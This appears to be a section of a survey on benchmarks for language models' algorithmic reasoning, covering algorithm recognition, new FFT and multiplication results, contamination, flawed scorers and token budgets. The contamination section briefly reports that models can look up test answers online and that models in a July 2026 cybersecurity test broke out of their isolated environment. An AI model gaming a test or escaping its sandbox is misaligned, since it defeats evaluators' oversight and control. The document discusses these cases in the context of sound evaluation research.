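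### Recognising problems that need the same algorithm

Before adapting a known algorithm, a programmer has to notice that it fits the problem. *AlgoSimBench* (Li and Mooney, 2025) tests this with 402 multiple-choice questions. Each gives a contest problem and asks which of four others needs the most similar algorithm. The right option has the same expert labels as the original problem but very different wording. The other three are worded like the original problem but need different methods.

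In one question, friends living along a line can each move one house, and the task is to find the smallest and largest number of houses they could occupy. A wrong option also has friends along a road, but the task is to find how soon they can meet, which calls for binary search. The right option, about cats playing a game with coloured ribbons, has a greedy solution like the original.

Random guessing would get 25%. A method that simply picked the most similar text, using a language model called BART, got 13.2%, so the misleading wording works as intended. LLMs did better when they first tried to solve each problem and then compared their attempts:

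| Model | Comparing problem texts | Comparing attempted solutions in English | Comparing expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.9% | 26.4% | 29.6% |
| GPT-4o | 41.5% | 53.2% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44.2% | 54.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 69.2% | 70.6% |
| o3-mini | 65.9% | 74.4% | 72.6% |

Even incorrect attempts could help, because a faulty program can still use the right kind of algorithm. Qwen3-8B wrote correct programs for only 17.9% of the problems, but comparing its programs raised its score from 47.5% to 57.0%. Li and Mooney also found no significant link between a problem's difficulty and the models' errors in recognising its method.

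They conclude that skill at writing code does not carry over well to other tasks. Models did better with attempted solutions, so a narrower explanation may be that they often judge similarity without first working out how to solve the problems. Replacing each problem with a short summary did not help, so removing the background story is not enough.

Even in the best result, a quarter of the answers are wrong, but some of these errors may come from the labels. The label "greedy" covers many ideas, and an expert could reasonably doubt that the questions about the cats and the friends need the same one. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

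### Predicting how well an algorithm will perform

Choosing between algorithms also requires some idea of how well each will work. Venkatesh, Kurapath and Melkote (2026), in *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models*, asked eight LLMs to predict the accuracy of four algorithms that infer causes from data. The researchers ran each algorithm 100 times on each of 13 data sets and measured its accuracy in four ways. Each LLM predicted a range for each measure, and a prediction counted as correct if the range contained the average over the 100 runs.

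The models were right in 15.9% of 1,664 cases, while ranges drawn at random were right in 36.5%. Only Claude Opus 4.6 did better than the random ranges, with 39.4%. GPT-5.2 scored 15.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 13.0%.

The comparison with random ranges sounds worse than it is, because the score rewards wide ranges. On a scale from 0 to 1, a range with two random ends contains the true value x with probability

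$$2x(1 - x)$$

which is 50% when x is 0.5. A model that always answered "0 to 1" would be right every time, but its answers would be useless. The low scores do show that the models' ranges were often in the wrong place for their width. A fairer test would also penalise unnecessary width.

Venkatesh and colleagues say the predicted ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the true confidence intervals. But one of their three prompts asked for a range covering 95% of typical runs, which is about ten times as wide as the usual confidence interval for an average of 100 runs. Much of the difference therefore comes from comparing a range for individual runs with a confidence interval for their average.

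Venkatesh and colleagues also gave the models little to reason from. Their prompts included the names of the data set and the algorithm and the numbers of variables and samples, but not the data. In two of the three prompts they told the model to give only figures, and they averaged the ranges from all three. They acknowledge that more reasoning might have helped.

The study attributes Claude's better score to memorised results, partly because its success with one algorithm, LiNGAM, fell from 47% on well-known data sets to 31% on new ones. The 31% is 5 correct answers out of 16, so chance could easily explain the drop. With the other three algorithms, Claude did better on the new data. The study is good evidence that these models cannot forecast performance figures from a short description. It did not ask the models to rank the algorithms, which is what someone choosing an algorithm needs.

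### Designing algorithms for open problems

In *FrontierCS*, Mang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested how well models design algorithms for problems with no known best solution. One task is to write a program that packs irregular blocks into as small a rectangle as possible. A checker confirms that the packing is valid and scores how tight it is. On 107 such algorithmic problems, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest average score of the models, 29 out of 100, while human experts averaged 95.

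Part of that gap comes from how Mang and colleagues chose the problems. They accepted a problem only if a human solution was much better than the best model's, and they also used human solutions to help set the scale for full marks. The models had to submit a program without running it. Taking the best of five attempts raised Gemini's score from 29 to 52.

A small hint also greatly improved GPT-5's results on block packing. GPT-5 could write a good search program, but it usually stored the blocks as a list of moves, which made overlaps hard to detect, and about 30% of its programs were invalid. When it was prompted to keep a grid of occupied cells, only about 10% of its programs scored zero, and nearly 80% scored between 80 and 85.

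### New algorithms for multiplication and the Fourier transform

By autumn 2026, an AI system had improved on some of the best-known algorithms in computer science, including the fast Fourier transform. The Fourier transform turns n numbers, such as samples of a sound, into n weighted sums that show which frequencies are present. Computing each sum separately takes about n² steps, while the fast method, published in 1965, takes about n log n.

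The same method speeds up multiplication. To multiply 1234 by 5678, one can multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other and add the products in columns. The column totals are 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying the tens gives 7,006,652. For two n-digit numbers, this takes n² digit products. *What AI math is like* (vitalik.eth, 2026) explains that one can get the column totals faster by transforming both lists of digits, multiplying the results entry by entry, and transforming back.

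In October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that beat n log n for both tasks. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, describes the gain for the transform as very theoretical. For multiplying n-bit numbers, Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, gives the new bound as

$$O\left(n (\log n)^{1 - \varepsilon}\right)$$

for some small positive number ε. Harvey notes that mathematicians widely believed n log n to be the limit. The model therefore cannot simply have repeated a result from its training data, because the literature pointed the other way.

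On 24 November, OpenAI settled the question for the Fourier transform in a standard model of computation, in which each step forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. As Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains, the minimum number of steps is

$$n \sqrt{\log n}$$

apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of log n. OpenAI also published a Lean version of the proof.

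OpenAI did the same for matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers the ordinary way takes about n³ steps, and researchers had been lowering the exponent since the late 1960s. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model reached an exponent of 9/4 in October and proved in November that no method can have a lower one.

Few of these discoveries will make software faster. vitalik.eth calls most of them "galactic", meaning that their fixed overhead is so large that they save time only on inputs far bigger than any used in practice. Even without that overhead, the new Fourier transform could be at most about four or five times faster on a million samples, because log n is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5.

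### How discovery can coexist with slips

Finding an algorithm and carrying it out tolerate errors very differently. A search for a new method can fail hundreds of times and still succeed if one attempt works and a reliable checker can identify it. In execution, errors compound: with 99% accuracy per step, a model has only a 0.7% chance of completing 500 steps correctly. But if it makes 500 independent attempts at a problem, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is just as small:

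$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$$

It would almost certainly solve the problem at least once.

This requires a checker that rejects wrong answers, such as Lean for proofs or a scoring program for block packing. A checker can also point to the faulty step, so the model can repair it and continue. In AlgBench, by contrast, the models could not run code, and in FrontierCS they received no feedback before submitting a program.

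An algorithm is much shorter than a record of its execution, so a model can write the algorithm and have a computer run it, as Simple-RTC does.

The contrast is also partly because most of the models that failed these tests date from 2024 and 2025, while a much newer OpenAI model produced the algorithms. Newer models also make fewer mistakes when executing algorithms, as GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect CLRS answers show.

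## Contamination and other faults of the tests

OpenAI's model could not have memorised its new multiplication algorithm, but every large language model has been trained on many descriptions of insertion sort and Dijkstra's algorithm. A good score on these may therefore reflect memory as well as computation. Researchers call this problem *contamination*. Scores can also mislead for simpler reasons, such as a scorer rejecting a correct answer or a model guessing the right one.

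### What the model may have seen

A model that has to find the shortest routes through a graph may have met three different things in training:

| In the training data | Example | Do newly generated instances remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact instance | The same graph with its answer | Yes, unless few instances are possible |
| The same problem with other numbers or words | Thousands of other graphs with their answers | No |
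| The algorithm | A textbook chapter on Dijkstra's algorithm | No |

Testing on new instances protects against exact copies in the training data because there are so many possible instances. Sixteen different numbers have about 2 × 10¹³ possible orders, and 64 nodes can form 2²⁰¹⁶ different graphs. Small sizes offer much less protection, since five numbers have only 120 orders and the standard Tower of Hanoi has only one puzzle for each number of disks.

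It is harder to rule out that a model has trained on similar problems with different numbers. A developer can train a model on output from the same generator that a test uses, as CLRS-Text did deliberately with Gemma 2B. Each test graph is then new but resembles thousands that the model has seen. A high score is still good evidence that the model can solve problems on graphs of that kind, but not that it can handle other sizes or types.

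Language models inevitably see textbook algorithms in training, because removing all the public code for them would mean removing basic computer science from the data. This may not be a fault. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) argue in *Benchmark Contamination* that prior access counts as contamination only when it lets a model earn its score by some means other than the ability being tested. A model that knows Dijkstra's algorithm can still be tested on whether it can carry it out on a new graph, and GNNs get similar help when they train on traces. But that knowledge spoils a test of whether the model can find the method for itself, which is why planning researchers disguise familiar domains with random names.

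Angulo and colleagues also describe contamination that happens during the test, when a model with access to files or the internet finds the answers. Any model that can browse the internet, for example, can open the fixed CLRS-Text files on Hugging Face. Changing the training data cannot prevent this, so evaluators have to block the network and read the record of what the model did. Even a block can fail, as it did in July 2026, when models taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment.

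### Duplicates in an open training set

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, but the developers of Olmo 3 published theirs. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all of its later training data for *semantic duplicates*. These are examples that are worded differently from a test problem but still teach a model how to solve it.

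Researchers searched the Olmo models' training data for semantic duplicates, which are test problems restated in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the test problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Developers' usual filters mostly look for shared strings of text, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

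The 76% figure needs some care. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a duplicate if it supplies the key insight for the test problem, so the figure partly measures exposure to the algorithm. It also counts a problem if even one of at least a hundred candidates is a duplicate. If an LLM judge wrongly accepted just 1% of candidates, independently of one another, it would flag

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

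of problems that have no duplicates at all. A second, stronger model checked the first judge's findings, which should have removed many such mistakes. On the other hand, the search covered only a small part of the pretraining text and must have missed some duplicates.

Training on such duplicates can raise a model's accuracy even on test puzzles it hasn't seen. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the puzzles in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to about 86%, as much as after training on exact copies. With four duplicates of each puzzle per 10,000 training examples, which they estimate is a realistic rate, accuracy on the unseen puzzles still rose by 10 to 11 points in three models. On ZebraLogic, however, training on rewritten puzzles barely raised accuracy.

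New puzzles built on a familiar template can therefore overstate a model's general skill. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also testing models on a related benchmark, since a gain on only one of the two suggests narrow learning. A suitable related benchmark can be hard to find. The one they paired with MuSR was so difficult that Olmo 3 scored close to chance, so its flat score there is only weak evidence of narrow learning.

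### Changing the problem so that the old solution fails

*AlgoBench* goes further and alters contest problems until their known solutions no longer work. In one original problem, the program must answer many questions about the sums of different stretches of a list of numbers. The standard solution stores running totals. For [3 1 4 1 5] these are [3 4 8 9 14], and the sum of the second to fourth numbers is 9 − 3 = 6. In the altered problem, the numbers can change between questions, and the program must find the largest number in a stretch instead of the sum. Running totals do not solve this version, so the program needs a different data structure.

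An LLM drafted 1,212 altered versions of 300 problems. Each had to pass four checks: the original solution fails on the altered problem, a new solution agrees with brute force on at least 1,000 small inputs, the wording differs enough from the original, and the new solution is fast enough. Only 598 passed, or about one usable problem for every two drafts.

*AlgoBench* then compares GPT-4o's scores by the year in which the original problem appeared:

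| Problems | From 2020 | From 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Altered | 44.2% | 40.7% |
| Gap | 38.2 points | 23.1 points |

The paper takes the larger gap for older problems as a sign of memorisation, since those problems have had longer to spread online. But older problems may also be easier, and the comparison does not control for difficulty by year. The nearly flat scores on altered problems are weak evidence against a difference in difficulty. Easier originals might be expected to produce easier variants, but the alteration may determine most of a variant's difficulty. Ease and exposure can also go together, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier Codeforces problems were more likely to have duplicates in the training data.

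A better test would use several models whose training data end at different dates, and problems with the same difficulty rating. If memorization were the cause, each model's score should drop for problems published after its own cutoff, whereas if difficulty were the cause, all the models' scores should drop for problems from the same years.

Memorization can't explain the whole gap. If GPT-4o had seen none of the 2024 problems, the alterations alone would account for 23 of the 38 points, leaving about 15 for memorization. Memorization can also make a model do worse on the altered problems. Of 400 failed GPT-4o programs, 42.3% used the algorithm for the original problem.

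The prompt also affects the scores. Most comparisons use scores from a prompt that asked for code and no explanation. With that prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 44.3% of the altered problems, but it solved 81.8% when it could reason first.

*AlgoBench* also has problems with its data. It fully verified its five main models on only 11 problems, so each problem is worth about 9 percentage points. One table shows GPT-4o falling from 76.9% to 50.0%, while another shows it scoring 72.7% on both the original and the altered problems. The results for two newer models cover 52 problems each. GPT-5.4 fell from 92.3% to 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 86.5% to 56.5%, though their scores on the altered problems rose to 69.9% and 74.1% when they reasoned before answering. The altered problems are clearly harder for these models, but the paper does not establish how much of the difference comes from memorisation.

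### Is CLRS static?

Generating instances takes much less work than rewriting problems. In *BeyondBench*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) generated instances for 44 tasks, from adding up lists to Sudoku, and tested 101 models. They describe CLRS as static and therefore vulnerable to contamination.

That is true of the data set but not of the software. Veličković and colleagues released CLRS with a generator that lets users choose the inputs and takes about an hour to produce the whole of CLRS-30. CLRS-Text draws new test instances for each evaluation. But the default CLRS-30 set is fixed, as Minder, Grötschla and colleagues (2023) note in *SALSA-CLRS*, and most GNN papers report scores on it. Researchers can fix this by generating a new test set, as Mohsenvand did as a check. The price is some noise, because two sets are never equally hard. For a model with a true accuracy of 80%,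 the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04$$

or 4 points with 100 instances, and 1.3 points with 1,000.

BeyondBench is less immune than it seems. Srivastava and colleagues used the same random seed, 42, in all their experiments, so anyone with the code and the settings can recreate the questions and train on them. Evaluators need to choose a new seed and keep it secret until the test is over. The number of different puzzles also looks too high. For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper claims more than 10¹⁸ instances, from 3 to 12 disks, random starting positions and peg names chosen from 26 letters. A legal position puts each disk on one of three pegs, so these choices give only

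$$26 \times 25 \times 24 \times \sum_{n=3}^{12} 3^n \approx 1.2 \times 10^{10}$$

instances, and fewer than 800,000 if puzzles that differ only in their peg names count as one. That is still plenty to make memorising them difficult.

Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects only against memorising exact instances. They count learning a general strategy from similar problems as genuine learning. They go too far in claiming that their results show older benchmarks overestimate reasoning. Models that score over 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, get about 50% on BeyondBench's hard suite. But that suite consists of puzzles such as Sudoku and graph colouring, which could explain the gap without any contamination if they are simply harder.

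### Detectors that miss contamination

When researchers cannot search the training data, they can look for signs of contamination in a model's behaviour. Many detectors assume that a model is more confident about text it has memorised. *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model. They then measured how often each contamination detector ranked a question the model had seen above one it had not. Right after this training, the best detector reached 89% and several others about 73%, compared with 50% for guessing.

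A short period of reinforcement learning then weakened the signal, and longer training weakened it further. The model still benefited from having seen the questions. After reinforcement learning on clean questions, it averaged 45.6% on the six benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for a model that had never seen them. When Wang and colleagues instead contaminated finished reasoning models as a last training step, almost all the detectors did no better than guessing. The models had also become more confident about unseen questions of the same type, so the detectors had little difference to measure. In the MuSR experiments, gains also spread to unseen puzzles.

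Better detectors may be possible. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) presents one for questions used in a model's reinforcement learning, and reports improvements of up to 30% over methods that performed close to guessing. For now, a negative result from a detector is poor evidence that a reasoning model is free of contamination.

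### When several answers are correct

A scorer can also mark a correct answer wrong if it accepts only one answer to a problem that has several. For example, a breadth-first search can start at node 0 of a square with edges 0–1, 0–2, 1–3 and 2–3. It can visit the nodes in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, reaching node 3 from node 1, or in the order 0, 2, 1, 3, reaching it from node 2. If each node points to the one it was reached from, and the start points to itself, then [0 0 0 1] and [0 0 0 2] are both correct.

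The answers [0 0 0 1] and [0 0 0 2] are both correct, but CLRS-30 always explores the node with the smaller index first, so it accepts only [0 0 0 1]. A model that answers [0 0 0 2] gets an element score of 75% and an exact-match score of zero.

McLeish and colleagues warn that telling the model about the lowest-index rule can cause new mistakes. A breadth-first search keeps discovered nodes in a queue and must take them in the order they joined, but GPT-4 may apply the rule to the queue as well. Suppose the edges are 0–3, 0–4, 3–1, 4–2 and 1–2, and the search starts at node 0. After it has processed nodes 0 and 3, the queue contains 4, then 1. A correct search takes 4 next and reaches node 2 in two steps from the start, while a model that takes 1 because it has the lower index reaches node 2 in three.

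McLeish and colleagues counted alternative answers as wrong, but for longest common subsequence they accepted two notations, a table of numbers or a table of arrows, because GPT-4 tended to draw the arrows used in textbooks.

A more thorough remedy is to check whether an answer is valid instead of comparing it with a reference. For shortest routes in a graph without edge lengths, every node except the start must point to a neighbour that is one step closer to the start, which a program can check quickly. But this tests only the result, and a valid result may be one that the algorithm could not have produced. Suppose nodes 3 and 4 are each joined to both 1 and 2, and nodes 1 and 2 are joined to the start, node 0. The answer [0 0 0 1 2], which lists the node that each node points to, gives shortest routes. No breadth-first search can produce it, because whichever of nodes 1 and 2 the search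 visits first will reach both 3 and 4. Researchers therefore have to decide whether they want to test the result or the search.

Depth-first search is harder to check. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Multiple Correct Solutions* needed a new algorithm for it, and simplified the task by fixing where the search restarts after finishing one part of the graph. Checking each pointer separately would not work, because combining pointers from 20 correct runs on 64-node graphs almost never gave a valid traversal. But checking whole answers gives no element score, so the results are hard to compare with those in earlier papers.

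BeyondBench uses solvers to list every valid answer and accepts any of them. Listing the answers also catches puzzles with no solution, such as the impossible river crossings in the Apple study. But the lists can grow quickly. There are 14,200 ways to place 12 queens on a 12-by-12 chessboard so that none attacks another, while checking one placement directly takes only 66 comparisons, one for each pair of queens.

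### Instances that are too easy

Random instances can be so easy that a model does not have to solve them. In a 3-SAT problem, each clause requires at least one of three statements to be true, and the question is whether all the clauses can hold at once. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) explains that random problems are equally likely to be solvable or not at about 4.267 clauses per variable. Well below this threshold, nearly all are solvable, so a model can score highly by always answering "satisfiable".

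Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, found that many models did tend to give that answer. To correct for this, they use pairs of nearly identical problems, one solvable and one not, and give credit only when a model gets both right. For example, "x or y", "x or not y" and "not x or y" all hold if x and y are both true, but if "not x or not y" is added, no choice of x and y satisfies all four. A model that always answers "satisfiable" gets half the individual questions right but no pairs, and one that guesses at random gets a quarter of the pairs on average.

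By this measure, models up to GPT-5 had very limited success on 3-SAT with more than 25 variables. On the easier 2-SAT, several reasoning models did very well even with more than 50 variables. Testing with pairs requires a solver to label them and twice as many questions for each result. A safeguard that takes less work is to ask for the values of the variables whenever a model answers "satisfiable" and check that they satisfy the formula.

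A wrong program can also pass if the test cases are weak. In one AlgoBench problem, the task is to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. In the sampled runs, the models' programs passed all the tests even though they used a greedy method that takes the items with the most value per unit of weight first. If the limit is 10 and the items are one of weight 6 and value 9 and two of weight 5 and value 7 each, that method takes the heavier item and has no room for another, so it stops at 9, while the two lighter items together are worth 14. Comparing programs with brute force on thousands of small cases would probably expose such errors, but someone would have to write a brute-force solution for every problem.

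For graphs, the usual weakness is too little variety. Minder and colleagues trained GNNs on random graphs of up to 16 nodes and tested them on three types of graph. At 16 nodes, the Pointer Graph Network got at least 98% of nodes right on breadth-first search and Dijkstra's algorithm for all three types. At 1,600 nodes, the type made a large difference:

| Algorithm | Random graphs | Mostly local links with some shortcuts | Flat graphs without crossing edges |
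|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.9% | 80.6% | 40.3% |
| Dijkstra | 92.2% | 72.5% | 51.0% |

A test on random graphs alone would have suggested that the network had nearly mastered breadth-first search. Adding other graph types takes little work, but a single number can no longer summarize the results.

Even the 98.9% overstates performance, because it is an element score. On a graph of 1,600 nodes, it means about 18 errors on average, and Minder and colleagues found that almost all the large graphs contained at least one error. Reporting exact match as well reveals this and takes almost no extra work.

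### Unequal token budgets

Models differ in how much they can write, so an answer that fits within one model's limit may be too long for another. Srivastava and colleagues therefore adjust the size of the problem. They estimate the tokens an answer needs and add 15% of the model's limit as a reserve. If the total exceeds 85% of the limit, they shrink the problem by a fifth at a time until it fits.

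The Tower of Hanoi test allows about 12 tokens per move, so an 8-disk solution takes 3,060 tokens. The reserve brings the total to 3,674, even without the prompt, which exceeds 85% of a 4,096-token limit (3,481). A model with that limit therefore gets a 6-disk puzzle, which takes 63 moves instead of 255. This avoids failing a model for running out of space, but it also gives models with low limits easier puzzles, so an average over such puzzles is not a fair basis for ranking models.

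Tools can also distort a ranking. GPT-5 leads BeyondBench with 83.6%, but the results for the GPT-5 family include runs with tools. Without them, GPT-5's score drops by about 17 points to roughly 67%, below o3 (80.4%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.3%), neither of which the paper marks as using tools. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, scores slightly higher than GPT-5-mini with tools and far lower without them.

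Readers often cannot correct for such differences. Angulo and colleagues had outside coders examine model reports and evaluation papers, and only 13% of these disclosed how much effort the evaluators had allowed the model, including its token budget. The figure is rough because the coders often disagreed.

A fairer comparison would give every model the same problems and a generous output limit, and report the score at each problem size together with the share of answers cut short. The obstacle is the price, since testing GPT-6 Astra alone on 1,000 questions for each of the 30 CLRS algorithms would cost about $5,000 to $7,500, at 17 to 25 cents per answer.
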